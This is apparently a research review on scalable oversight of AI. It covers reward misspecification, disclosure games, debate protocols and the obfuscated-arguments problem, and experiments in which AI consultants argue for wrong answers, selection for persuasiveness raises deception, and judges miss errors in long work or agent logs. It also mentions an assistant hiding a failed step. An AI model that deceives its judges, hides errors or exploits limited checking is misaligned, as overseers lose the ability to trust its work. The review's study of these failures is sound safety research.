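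The final loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. First, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or harmful. This is true, for instance, if each additional unit of a good thing adds less value but takes at least as many resources to produce. Second, at least one unrewarded attribute must be able to fall very far. In the example, the floor at zero limits the damage to about 2 points, and the designer could have gained overall by stopping the system at 20. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this work among several papers that discuss limiting optimisation as a safeguard.

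Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. The system could hold every unrewarded attribute constant, or the designer could keep changing the reward to cover whatever currently matters most. They prove that changing the reward works if the system wastes no resources and moves slowly enough. But their designer sees the state of the world before each change, and a non-expert judge who can't see well-being fall won't know to start rewarding it.

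Rewarding signs of progress carries a different risk. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the goal earns a large reward *M*, but it also commits the system to a very long time in a low-reward state. If the system is also rewarded for a stage on the way to the goal, it can earn an average of *M*/20 by staying there, more than it would average by going on. The size of this failure depends on the long delay, and with a short one the system would earn more by reaching the goal.

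### Suspicion of what the expert leaves out

The assistant could hide its errors only because the judge wasn't suspicious enough. In *Good News and Bad News*, Paul Milgrom (1981) showed how much a buyer can learn by being suspicious. In his model, a seller knows how good a product is and wants the highest price. The seller can keep quiet about the quality but can't give false evidence.

Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10, with every level equally common, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay 5.5, so anyone with a product of 6 or better would gain by proving its quality. Buyers would then infer that a silent seller has something between 1 and 5 and offer 3. Now sellers with a 4 or a 5 gain by proving their quality too, which lowers the offer to 2, and so on until only the worst seller has no reason to disclose. Buyers learn the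 quality of every product, even though sellers care only about the price.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked what a decision maker must know to rely on an expert who has a stake in her decision. She should assume the worst that is consistent with what the expert has told her. To do that, she has to know which way the expert wants to push her and which relevant matters the expert has facts about. She also has to be able to verify whatever the expert discloses.

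A patient considering eye surgery can guess that her surgeon would like to operate. If the surgeon doesn't mention how many patients need a second operation, the patient should suspect that the number is high, but only if she knows that surgeons track it. If it has never occurred to her that some patients need a second operation, she won't notice the omission.

Competition can help a judge who isn't sophisticated enough to do this. Milgrom and Roberts show that even a naive decision-maker can reach the right decision if several informed parties can each produce verifiable evidence and, whenever she leans towards the wrong decision, at least one of them prefers the decision she would make with all the facts. That party then has both the motive and the evidence to change her mind. Having more than one expert isn't enough, because two surgeons who both want to operate may leave out the same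 fact.

Suspicion also works only if an expert with nothing to hide can prove it. The seller of a good product has evidence of its quality, but an assistant that stopped after installing the driver can't show that it didn't try to install CUDA and fail. The judge can't tell the two cases apart, so they have to suspect both. Developers could help by recording every command in a log that the assistant can't alter.

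In these results, the judge doesn't need to know what the expert knows, but she does need to know what kinds of information the expert could have disclosed. This might be manageable for someone buying a used car, who knows to ask about accidents and mileage. In a 100-page report on monetary policy, the author might have left out many more things, and the reader wouldn't have time to read them all if they were disclosed.

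### Whether checking is easier than producing

A judge may not need to know everything the expert knows, because people can often check work they couldn't have done. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but only a few seconds to multiply 83 by 97. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check.

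*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. Jan Leike, its lead author, defended this assumption in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. If he is right, a reward based on approval can lead to work well beyond what the judge could do herself.

johnswentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, is much less hopeful about buyers who lack expertise. His post claims that things go wrong by default when people pay for thinking they couldn't do themselves. Jonathan Paulson replied in the comments that this proves too much, since most white-collar jobs consist of such work. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone alone, and the head of Boeing could not design a modern plane.

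In his answer, johnswentworth said that most successful outsourcing has another explanation. Sometimes the buyer could have done the work, only wants to keep up appearances, or is buying a standard product that other experts monitor. Placebos easily fool patients, for example, but other doctors have some idea of which treatments should work. He granted that there are exceptions and expects disappointing results more often than complete failures.

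johnswentworth's own example is his uncle in the septic business, who hired someone to write a simple app for keeping track of customers. The app was slow and buggy. Another commenter, Simon Fischer, pointed out that noticing this doesn't require knowing how to program. johnswentworth agreed and said his uncle had noticed, but that picking a competent developer does require it.

This reply matters less for AI training than for hiring. The uncle had to choose a developer before he saw the app, and he couldn't afford to try many. A company training a model can generate thousands of apps and reward the fast ones, so it only has to recognise good work once it's done. The more worrying defects are those the uncle wouldn't notice by using the app, such as a security hole that exposes his customers' addresses.

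DirectedEvolution, a third commenter, listed achievements that were hard to produce but easy to check. President Kennedy would not have needed to understand rockets to see whether astronauts landed on the Moon and came home. A conventional trial could show that the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked. On this view, a non-expert can outsource a project if its success is easy to see, she can offer a good enough reward, and some group of experts can do it. She can also outsource a larger project if she can divide it into parts that meet these conditions.

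The vaccine example shows how much people's ability to judge a solution depends on the available methods. According to DirectedEvolution, Louis XV had the money and status to reward someone for a smallpox vaccine, but his contemporaries had no standard way to tell whether a medicine worked. Clinical trials later made this kind of work much easier to check, even though patients were no smarter. johnswentworth roughly agreed with this account, and thinks people will be able to delegate more alignment research as their own understanding improves.

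Both sides have good examples, and I think the dispute persists partly because "easier" can mean several things.

 

Checking may take less time than producing and still take more time than the judge has. If a piece of work takes 1,000 hours to produce and 1% of that, or 10 hours, to check, a judge with one hour will miss most of it. For her to check all the work in that hour, the percentage would have to fall as tasks got larger.

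To remove the incentive to fake an answer, checking has to be easy enough for the judge to do, however much work an honest answer takes. For example, finding the exact number of primes below a trillion is hard, but anyone can write down a plausible eleven-digit number in a few seconds. An expert who is paid for approval can submit either one, because the judge can't tell them apart by looking.

Some claims also have short refutations but no short proofs. A single crash refutes the claim that a program has no bugs, but proving that claim may require examining everything the program can do. Large pieces of work usually depend on claims like this, because a reader wants to know that nothing in the work is seriously wrong. A judge assessing such a claim would benefit from having someone else look for a counterexample.

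### What debate can do in theory

Irving and colleagues analysed debate by replacing the judge with a computer program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the program can answer only fairly easy questions. If one expert gives it evidence to check, it can also answer questions in NP. If a second expert may reply, it can answer harder questions, and each further reply adds to the range.

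When the number of replies can grow with the question, the program can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. This includes perfect play in any board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the result by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge asks her to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. If she gives the correct 41,538 for the lower half, she has to claim 38,462 for the upper half, which is too many. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice divides that in the same way. After about twenty rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

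The judge has done some addition and one real check, and doubling the range would add only one round. In the audit model, the judge chose checks at random, so the number she needed grew in proportion to the length of the work. Here the number hardly grows, because an informed opponent chooses what she checks. If real debates worked this well, the divergence claim would be false for any work that two experts could argue over in this way.

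*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical dispute about software. A reviewer says that one function in a large program returns the wrong value. The programmer traces through the function, the reviewer objects to a step that calls a library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer then says that the company uses a different version of the library, which the judge can check without understanding the program.

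The theorem assumes that both experts play perfectly and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. Irving and colleagues doubt that people always meet this standard, because people tend to accept bad arguments for things they already believe. A judge also has to rule against an expert for one refuted point, even if the expert's other points sound convincing. And some good arguments combine many pieces of evidence, none of which settles the matter alone. Irving and colleagues suggest that experts state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack overconfidence.

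### Errors that nobody can find

The prime-counting debate also works only because Bob can tell which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

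It can arise even in arithmetic. Suppose a number is the product of two different primes, each about 300 digits long. Computers can quickly establish that such a number isn't prime, but no known method for ordinary computers can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible smaller factors into a hundred ranges and claims that none contains a factor.

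Bob knows that one of the hundred claims is false, but he doesn't know which. If he picks a range without a factor, Alice is right about that range and wins. If he picks the range that contains a factor, she divides it into another hundred. To win, he would need to guess correctly about 150 times in a row. The debate would look the same to the judge if the number really were prime.

In this case, Bob could explain the test that shows the number isn't prime. In other cases, he may have no argument that the judge can follow. The judge could refuse to believe any long argument that Bob doubts, but then she would also reject correct arguments. The problem affects Bob as well as the judge, and it gets worse as tasks get larger, because a longer argument has more places to hide an error.

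The original theory had a related weakness, in that it could require the honest debater to do an impossible amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had already addressed this with protocols that let the honest debater win with a reasonable amount of computing, even against a dishonest opponent who does exponentially more. The protocols avoid obfuscation by having the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For the program in the earlier example, they would document how and why every piece of code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version for people can be too long for an AI system to write, even when the version for AI systems is short.

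The 2025 protocol keeps the shorter debates. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to choose one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

In the example with the 600-digit number, Bob can give each of Alice's hundred claims a probability of 99%. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably find an estimate that is far off. Her argument fails because it needs all hundred claims to be true, and a 99% probability for each doesn't establish that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using about as much computing as she does.

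Some correct arguments lose too. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't much affect the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion depends on a hundred independent steps all being right. If each has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of 90%, but if Bob says 99% instead, it falls to 37%. Alice would have trouble showing that Bob's slightly lower number is wrong. She would do better with overlapping evidence, such as many tests of the same program, so that no single doubt matters much.

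This requirement matters for large tasks because, when a result depends on every step, small doubts add up as the steps multiply. The protocol will then reject sound work unless Alice can find a sturdier argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting sound work the safer mistake, and think arguments that depend so precisely on imprecise human judgments deserve suspicion. Stability is also hard to define. An earlier preprint defined it in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and corrected the error.

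The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also depends on Bob adapting to her. The proof fixes her strategy and then constructs a Bob who does well against it, by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. A developer would have to achieve something similar in training, where both models keep changing.

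## Experiments on judges who hear one side or both

The proofs about debate assume that judges and experts behave in particular ways. To see how people and AI systems behave, researchers have assigned experts to argue for answers known to be right or wrong and counted how often judges believed them. In the experiments below, nobody trained the experts on the judges' verdicts, so any effect comes from the advocacy itself.

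### Stories the judge can't read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) took the questions for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test based on long texts. They used science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters and chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but got right with unlimited time. The judge saw the question and two possible answers, but not the story. The experts had the story and could send the judge short messages containing quotes from it. The software marked genuine quotes, so an expert couldn't forge a passage but could still lie about the plot or leave things out.

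A consultant argued for one of the two answers, picked at random, while debaters took one answer each. The judge could ask questions and stop at any point, and each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score. Most of the experts were students from New York University's debating team.

Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. The comparison is a little rough, because the experimenters added consultancy partway through and the group of debaters changed over the months.

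Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, since it forces the expert to defend a wrong answer half the time. If the consultants split evenly, the honest ones must have won about 88% of the time to bring the total to 74%. An expert who knew the right answer and only wanted approval would therefore have done better to tell the truth. But the truth may be expensive to find. In the terms of the audit model, an expert with a wrong answer and a fee of 100 loses 48 on average by keeping it, so replacing it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. (Kenton and colleagues later tried a version in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.)

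The judges saw very little of the stories, on average 3.5% in debates and 5.8% in consultancies, and only the parts an expert chose to show them. A busy reader may also see only a few pages of a long report, but can choose which ones. The experiment wasn't designed to compare short stories with long ones, so it can't test the divergence claim. Michael and colleagues predict that hidden evidence will become a bigger problem when the answer draws on more material.

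With GPT-4 as the expert, judges did about equally well in debates (78%) and consultancies (80%). GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. These results are for a 2023 model, and other models soon did better.

### Why the judges made mistakes

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a larger version of the experiment, with GPT-4-Turbo writing all the arguments. They limited every transcript to 900 words, so judges read about as much in consultancies as in debates. Across 953 verdicts, human judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. People who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong 40% of the time.

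Khan and colleagues then went through all 161 mistakes and recorded what had contributed to each. One mistake could have several causes. The table leaves out causes that contributed to fewer than 5% of the mistakes in both set-ups.

| Cause of the mistake | Share of mistaken consultancies | Share of mistaken debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a wrong consultant | 74% | – |
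| Judge believed a wrong consultant who had no plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Judge misread or overlooked something | 11% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a mistaken hunch | 3% | 5% |
| Expert on the right side chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |
| Expert on the right side didn't answer the opponent properly | – | 26% |
| Exchange was hard to follow | 1% | 9% |
| Expert on the right side ignored the judge's questions | 3% | 5% |
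| Quotes couldn't easily show the right answer | 5% | 26% |
| Right answer depended on large inferences | 4% | 14% |

In about three-quarters of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence, often despite asking for it. When a consultant produces no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists. The same is true of anything the assistant's log doesn't mention.

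This fits the claim about limits only loosely. The judges were limited mainly because the experimenters didn't let them see the story. Inattention contributed to only 11% of the mistaken consultancies. In debates, the most common problem was with the expert arguing for the right answer, who often failed to use a quote that would have settled the question. Michael and colleagues found more inattention among their judges, who missed a clear argument in 20% of mistaken consultancies and 38% of mistaken debates.

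Some of these mistakes may matter less in training. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six people's verdicts on the same debate question, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%, perhaps because individual mistakes cancelled out. A reward model also averages out individual mistakes, but it will learn any mistake that most judges share.

### Selecting for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of selecting arguments for approval. An AI expert wrote several versions of each argument, often 16, and another AI, which like the judge couldn't read the story, picked the most convincing one. This is close to the earlier model of picking the best-liked answer. In most of these tests, the judge was also an AI.

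The judges' accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive but rose as debaters did. When the experts were GPT-4-Turbo and each argument was chosen from 16 versions, the AI judges were right in 54% of consultancies and 76% of debates.

Judges' accuracy falls in consultancy partly because they already accept most right answers. Better arguments therefore mostly lead them to accept more wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, which makes her 75% accurate when half the answers are right. If better arguments raise those rates to 95% and 60%, her accuracy drops to 67.5%. If the consultant always persuaded her, it would be 50%.

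Another possible reason, according to Khan and colleagues, is that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for right answers and bad at arguing for wrong ones, so there were more deceptive arguments left to find through selection. In debates, both sides improved, but the side with the right answer improved more. The stronger debaters also used more genuine quotes.

This result supports the incentive claim more directly than the 40% figure does, because it shows that choosing arguments for their appeal can make deception more successful. But the consultant had to defend whichever answer it was assigned, so selection could change only its arguments, whereas a model in training can switch to right answers if those win more often. Reinforcement learning can also change a model much more than picking from 16 versions does.

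It is less certain that people respond as the AI judges did. In a smaller test with human judges, Khan and colleagues used experts that AI judges had found less persuasive. The human judges' accuracy then depended less on whether a consultant argued for the right or wrong answer, and they made more mistakes after debates. However, these experts were older or weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, which may simply have been worse at finding evidence.

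Khan and colleagues also varied what the AI judges could see while keeping the questions the same, which is the right kind of test for the claim about limits. The judges did best when they saw only quotes chosen by the experts, and worst when they saw only the experts' arguments. Access to evidence therefore mattered a great deal, and the experts' arguments on balance helped the wrong side.

Longer exchanges had mixed effects. Over as many as six rounds, the judges became less willing to believe consultants, and their accuracy improved. Longer debates didn't help GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, and GPT-3.5 became much less accurate after the second round. A weak judge may not be able to use the extra material, even if it contains what she needs.

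### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the science-fiction stories had no reason to favour either answer. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. They gave a first verdict, read three rounds of arguments by GPT-4o, which could cite scientific sources, and then gave a final verdict. They could ask questions during the rounds.

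Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. The consultants might seem to have had almost no effect, but the average hides two large effects that cancelled out. The detailed results imply the following:

| What the participant heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant who was right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| A consultant who was wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |
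| A debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

Consultants who were right persuaded 75% of the people who had started with the wrong answer, while consultants who were wrong persuaded 51% of those who had started with the right one. But more people started with the right answer, so the consultants did about as much harm as good overall.

Participants accepted 84% of consultants' correct answers and 63% of their wrong ones. An expert paid 100 for each accepted answer would lose only 21 on average by giving a wrong one, compared with 48 in the experiment with student debaters. One possible reason for the difference is that the earlier judges had also served as debaters and knew that a consultant might be lying.

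Rahman and colleagues write that judges often resisted consultants who disagreed with them. Their figures suggest this resistance was fairly weak, since the judge ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 60% of those sessions. Even judges who had been right and at least 70% confident gave up the right answer in 27% of consultancies, compared with 13% of debates.

Debate helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning correct answers. Participants with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Among sceptics, final accuracy was 4.7 points higher after debates than after consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance.

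### The same facts in different words

An opponent can correct a false claim, but style may still influence the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with AI-written debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The experimenters rewrote only one side's speeches to make them longer, fill them with jargon, include logical fallacies or rely on a first impression.

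Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story. On average, rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish an effect for any one of the four techniques.

The figure may be higher than ordinary rewriting would achieve, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it persuaded at least one of six AI models and dissuaded none. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not come from style alone. Still, the incentive claim needs only some way of gaining approval that doesn't depend on being right, and this experiment found one that worked despite an opponent's replies.

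Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. However, that accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap could come from the stories themselves. With only four stories, it is hard to tell.

Only 30% of people correctly identified which side showed a bias. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the bias may have protected them from it, or people who already disbelieved a side may have been quicker to call it biased.

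### Judges who can see the whole question

A judge who can't read the text may make mistakes because she lacks evidence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) instead used short questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants needed nothing beyond the question if they could work out the answer or already knew it. In a trial run, people given two options per question got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

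Participants discussed five of the questions with an AI system for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the system was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The experimenters then measured how often it persuaded people. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the system that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues regard the two systems as equally persuasive in that case.

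So people could learn to distrust a bad adviser only from a record of the right answers, not from the conversations. Where no such record exists, repeated contact with the expert may not teach the judge whether to trust the expert.

These results also count against the small-task claim, at least for questions whose right answers surprise people. The questions were short and participants could see all of them, yet their approval depended little on whether the adviser was right. Jones and colleagues found that, in general, true answers were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already confident.

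People also followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% compared with 65%) in an experiment where they did get feedback. In the QuALITY experiments of 2023, students had been better than GPT-4 at defending wrong answers. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but GPT-4's weaker performance in 2023 is no longer a good guide to how well AI systems persuade.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) let 106 freelancers research a model's answers online. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. Afterwards, the freelancers were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This complicates the limits claim, because a judge with more time and better sources can also use them to find reasons to agree.

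Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI system answered more factual questions correctly than either could alone. They suspect that people often just answered the questions they knew and accepted the system's answers to the rest, which would raise the score without anyone checking the system's work. The judge's approval would then be no evidence of quality on the questions she knew least about.

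### An explanation is enough

AI judges can also make mistakes when they have all the evidence. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI judges charts and medical images, each with a question about it and a proposed answer. The researchers kept the answers the same and changed only the accompanying explanations.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
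|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| An ordinary explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| A deliberately persuasive explanation | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Deliberate persuasion worked no better than an ordinary explanation. The persuasive versions used 41 techniques, including threats, and the more rhetorical ones were no more effective than the rest. But an explanation had to support the particular answer to work. Judges became slightly stricter when given empty text in the form of an explanation, and much stricter when given an explanation from another question.

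The judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. They had lowered their standard for accepting an answer, but their ability to tell right from wrong had not clearly changed. A developer who looked only at accuracy might not notice that the judges were accepting more wrong answers.

The effect on training would depend on which answers had explanations. If all of them did, approval would rise for all of them and the ranking might stay much the same. If only some did, those would win more often whether or not they were right, and training would teach the model to explain itself. This is a mild form of the incentive claim. Explanations can be useful for other reasons, but here they raised approval without clearly helping the judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

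On average, the open models were much easier to sway as judges than the proprietary ones. Two proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when these came with explanations. On a separate set of questions, however, Luna showed the usual weakness and rejected fewer.

Cai and colleagues also gave judges deliberately wrong answers to easy questions, including ones the judges answered correctly on their own. Persuasive explanations still led the judges to make mistakes. Missing evidence and lack of ability don't explain these mistakes, because the judges could have answered the questions themselves and compared the answers. Even telling the judges to solve the question first didn't reliably prevent the mistakes.

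## Measurements of checking accuracy as the work grows

The experiments on advocacy varied who argued and how, but rarely how much there was to check. If the divergence claim is right, judges should miss more errors as the work gets longer, and under the limits claim they should do so because they run short of attention, time or understanding. Some evidence on both claims comes from studies of programmers, journal reviewers and users of AI agents checking long pieces of work. Most of the errors in these studies were honest mistakes or were planted by researchers, and an expert trying to win approval would probably get more errors past the judge.

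### Small and large code changes

Software teams often have a second programmer review a change to a program before adopting it. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) asked 50 people, mostly professional developers, to review one small change and two larger ones that contained planted defects. The reviewers found a significantly larger share of the defects in the small change than in the larger ones. This supports the divergence claim fairly directly, but the changes contained different code and different defects, so the larger ones may have been harder as well as longer.

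*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a 2017 study of ordinary review records by dos Santos and Nunes, in which larger changes also did worse on every measure of effective review. However, nobody knows how many defects there were to find in such reviews.

The best-known figure in the field comes from SmartBear, which sells code review software and advises people to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The advice is based on a study of reviews at Cisco that counted how many defects reviewers found per line. A lower count per line in a large change could mean that reviewers missed more defects, or just that the change contained fewer, for instance because a programmer had renamed something in a hundred places.

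Controlled experiments avoid this problem but use small pieces of work. *First Come First Served* (2022) used a five-file code change and explains that a larger one might have shown a stronger effect but would have led more participants to give up. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) used about 100 lines across seven files, an amount an AI agent can produce in a minute or two.

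### Errors planted in research papers

Journal reviewers check longer work, and two experiments at the *British Medical Journal* measured how much they catch. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn introduced eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight.

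Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about 70% of the major errors. Training made little difference. The reviewers most often caught a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejection mentioned it.

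These figures may understate what the reviewers noticed, because someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list seven more. Reviewers also differ in what they think is worth raising. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the first one's points. Still, experts approved a paper of ordinary length while missing serious errors in it. None of this shows whether they would have missed more in a paper twice as long.

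AI reviewers now find many more planted errors than those human reviewers did, although the papers and errors were different. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, and together the systems caught 93. He didn't count false alarms, so a system that flagged everything could have scored well. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best systems found 71% and 61% of 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers, and 77% and 81% of 180 planted in machine-learning papers. Two smaller reviewing models tuned for machine-learning papers found less than 3% in either field.

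These systems could take in every page, and the best of them still missed between a fifth and a third of the errors. The audit model does not account for judges missing errors they look at, and these results measure how often that happens. The difference between the best and worst reviewers is also much larger than any effect of length that these studies could have detected.

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's experiment were all omissions, where he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A reviewer who goes through a paper line by line can notice missing information only if she knows what to expect.

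### The same error on one page and in a whole paper

The closest thing to a clean test of how size affects checking accuracy used AI models as the checkers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) collected real papers with known errors, some as long as 140,000 characters with 90 figures. For 36 of the errors, the researchers showed five models either the whole paper or only the page with the error. The error and the instructions were the same in both cases, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the surrounding material.

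Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most when given a single page instead of the whole paper. The share of the 36 errors that it found rose by 13.5 percentage points, or about five errors. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, did no better with one page, which suggests that it couldn't recognise the errors even with little other material to check.

If this holds generally, length mainly affects judges who would recognise the error if they came to it. Their accuracy starts higher, so it can drop more. A judge who doesn't know that a statistical test is invalid will miss the error in a one-page note as well as in a book, so her accuracy starts out poor and can stay flat as the work grows.

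The comparison left out mathematical errors and errors that span several sections, because a single page wouldn't have contained enough to detect them. Length would be expected to matter most for those errors. There is also a bias in the other direction, because choosing the right page does part of the judge's work: a judge who receives one page out of fifty can guess that something on it is wrong. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may lose less accuracy in long documents.

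### People checking AI agents' work

An AI agent that carries out a task over many steps usually leaves a record of its actions, which the user can read before accepting the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people use these records. In the first of three small studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm each used a web-browsing agent for three tasks.

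| Task | Attempts that ended with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular shop in the basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every appetiser with tuna on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The person and the agent share responsibility for these results, since the person could step in at any time. In the one failed pizza order, the participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items, and the participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the section on appetisers, although that section's heading was visible on the screen.

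The answer to the aquarium question is a single number, but checking it requires looking up several prices and the age limits for children's tickets. Participants found the agent's record of these steps wordy, repetitive, and hard to return to after doing something else. Summaries were not a simple solution. In the second study, another 12 people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary, and found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had been reasonable.

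Reading such a record correctly is difficult in itself. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a new interface for following agents and a test in which eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as which files it had produced. The record contained all the answers, but people got only 80% right with the comparison interface and 93% with the new one. They only had to look things up, not judge whether the agent had done the task well.

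*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summarising long documents and found that 73% reported no human evaluation of the summaries their models wrote. In its own tests, people agreed much more closely about whether a summary was faithful to its source when they judged it clause by clause instead of as a whole. Judging half of the clauses ranked the summaries almost the same way as judging them all. This fits the earlier point that a sample is enough when errors are frequent, though a sample wouldn't reliably find a single clause that reversed the meaning of the summary.

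### Confidence on harder problems

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) followed students and staff at a German university over six months as they solved problems with whatever help they liked, including ChatGPT. All three surveys used the same four mathematical problems, and the last had 23 participants.

| Problem in the last survey | Share who thought their solution was right | Share of answers that were right |
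|---|---|---|
| 20% of 150 | 100% | 95.2% |
| Finding the right angle in a triangle | 93.8% | 81.0% |
| The probability of two dependent draws | 88.2% | 66.7% |
| Maximising profit under several constraints | 93.8% | 47.8% |

On the last problem, 11 of 23 answers were correct, and 93.8% of the people who reported their confidence were confident. That percentage can only be 15 of 16 people, a smaller group because the questionnaire was designed to include the confidence question only for people who had used ChatGPT. At least four of the 15 confident people must have been wrong, since only 11 answers were correct, and as many as 12 could have been wrong.

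The published figures are also inconsistent. One table in the study lists the share of right answers to this problem as 13.0% instead of 47.8%. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same survey, gives a gap of 80.8 points between confidence and accuracy, which follows from the 13.0% figure. The count of 11 correct answers supports 47.8%.

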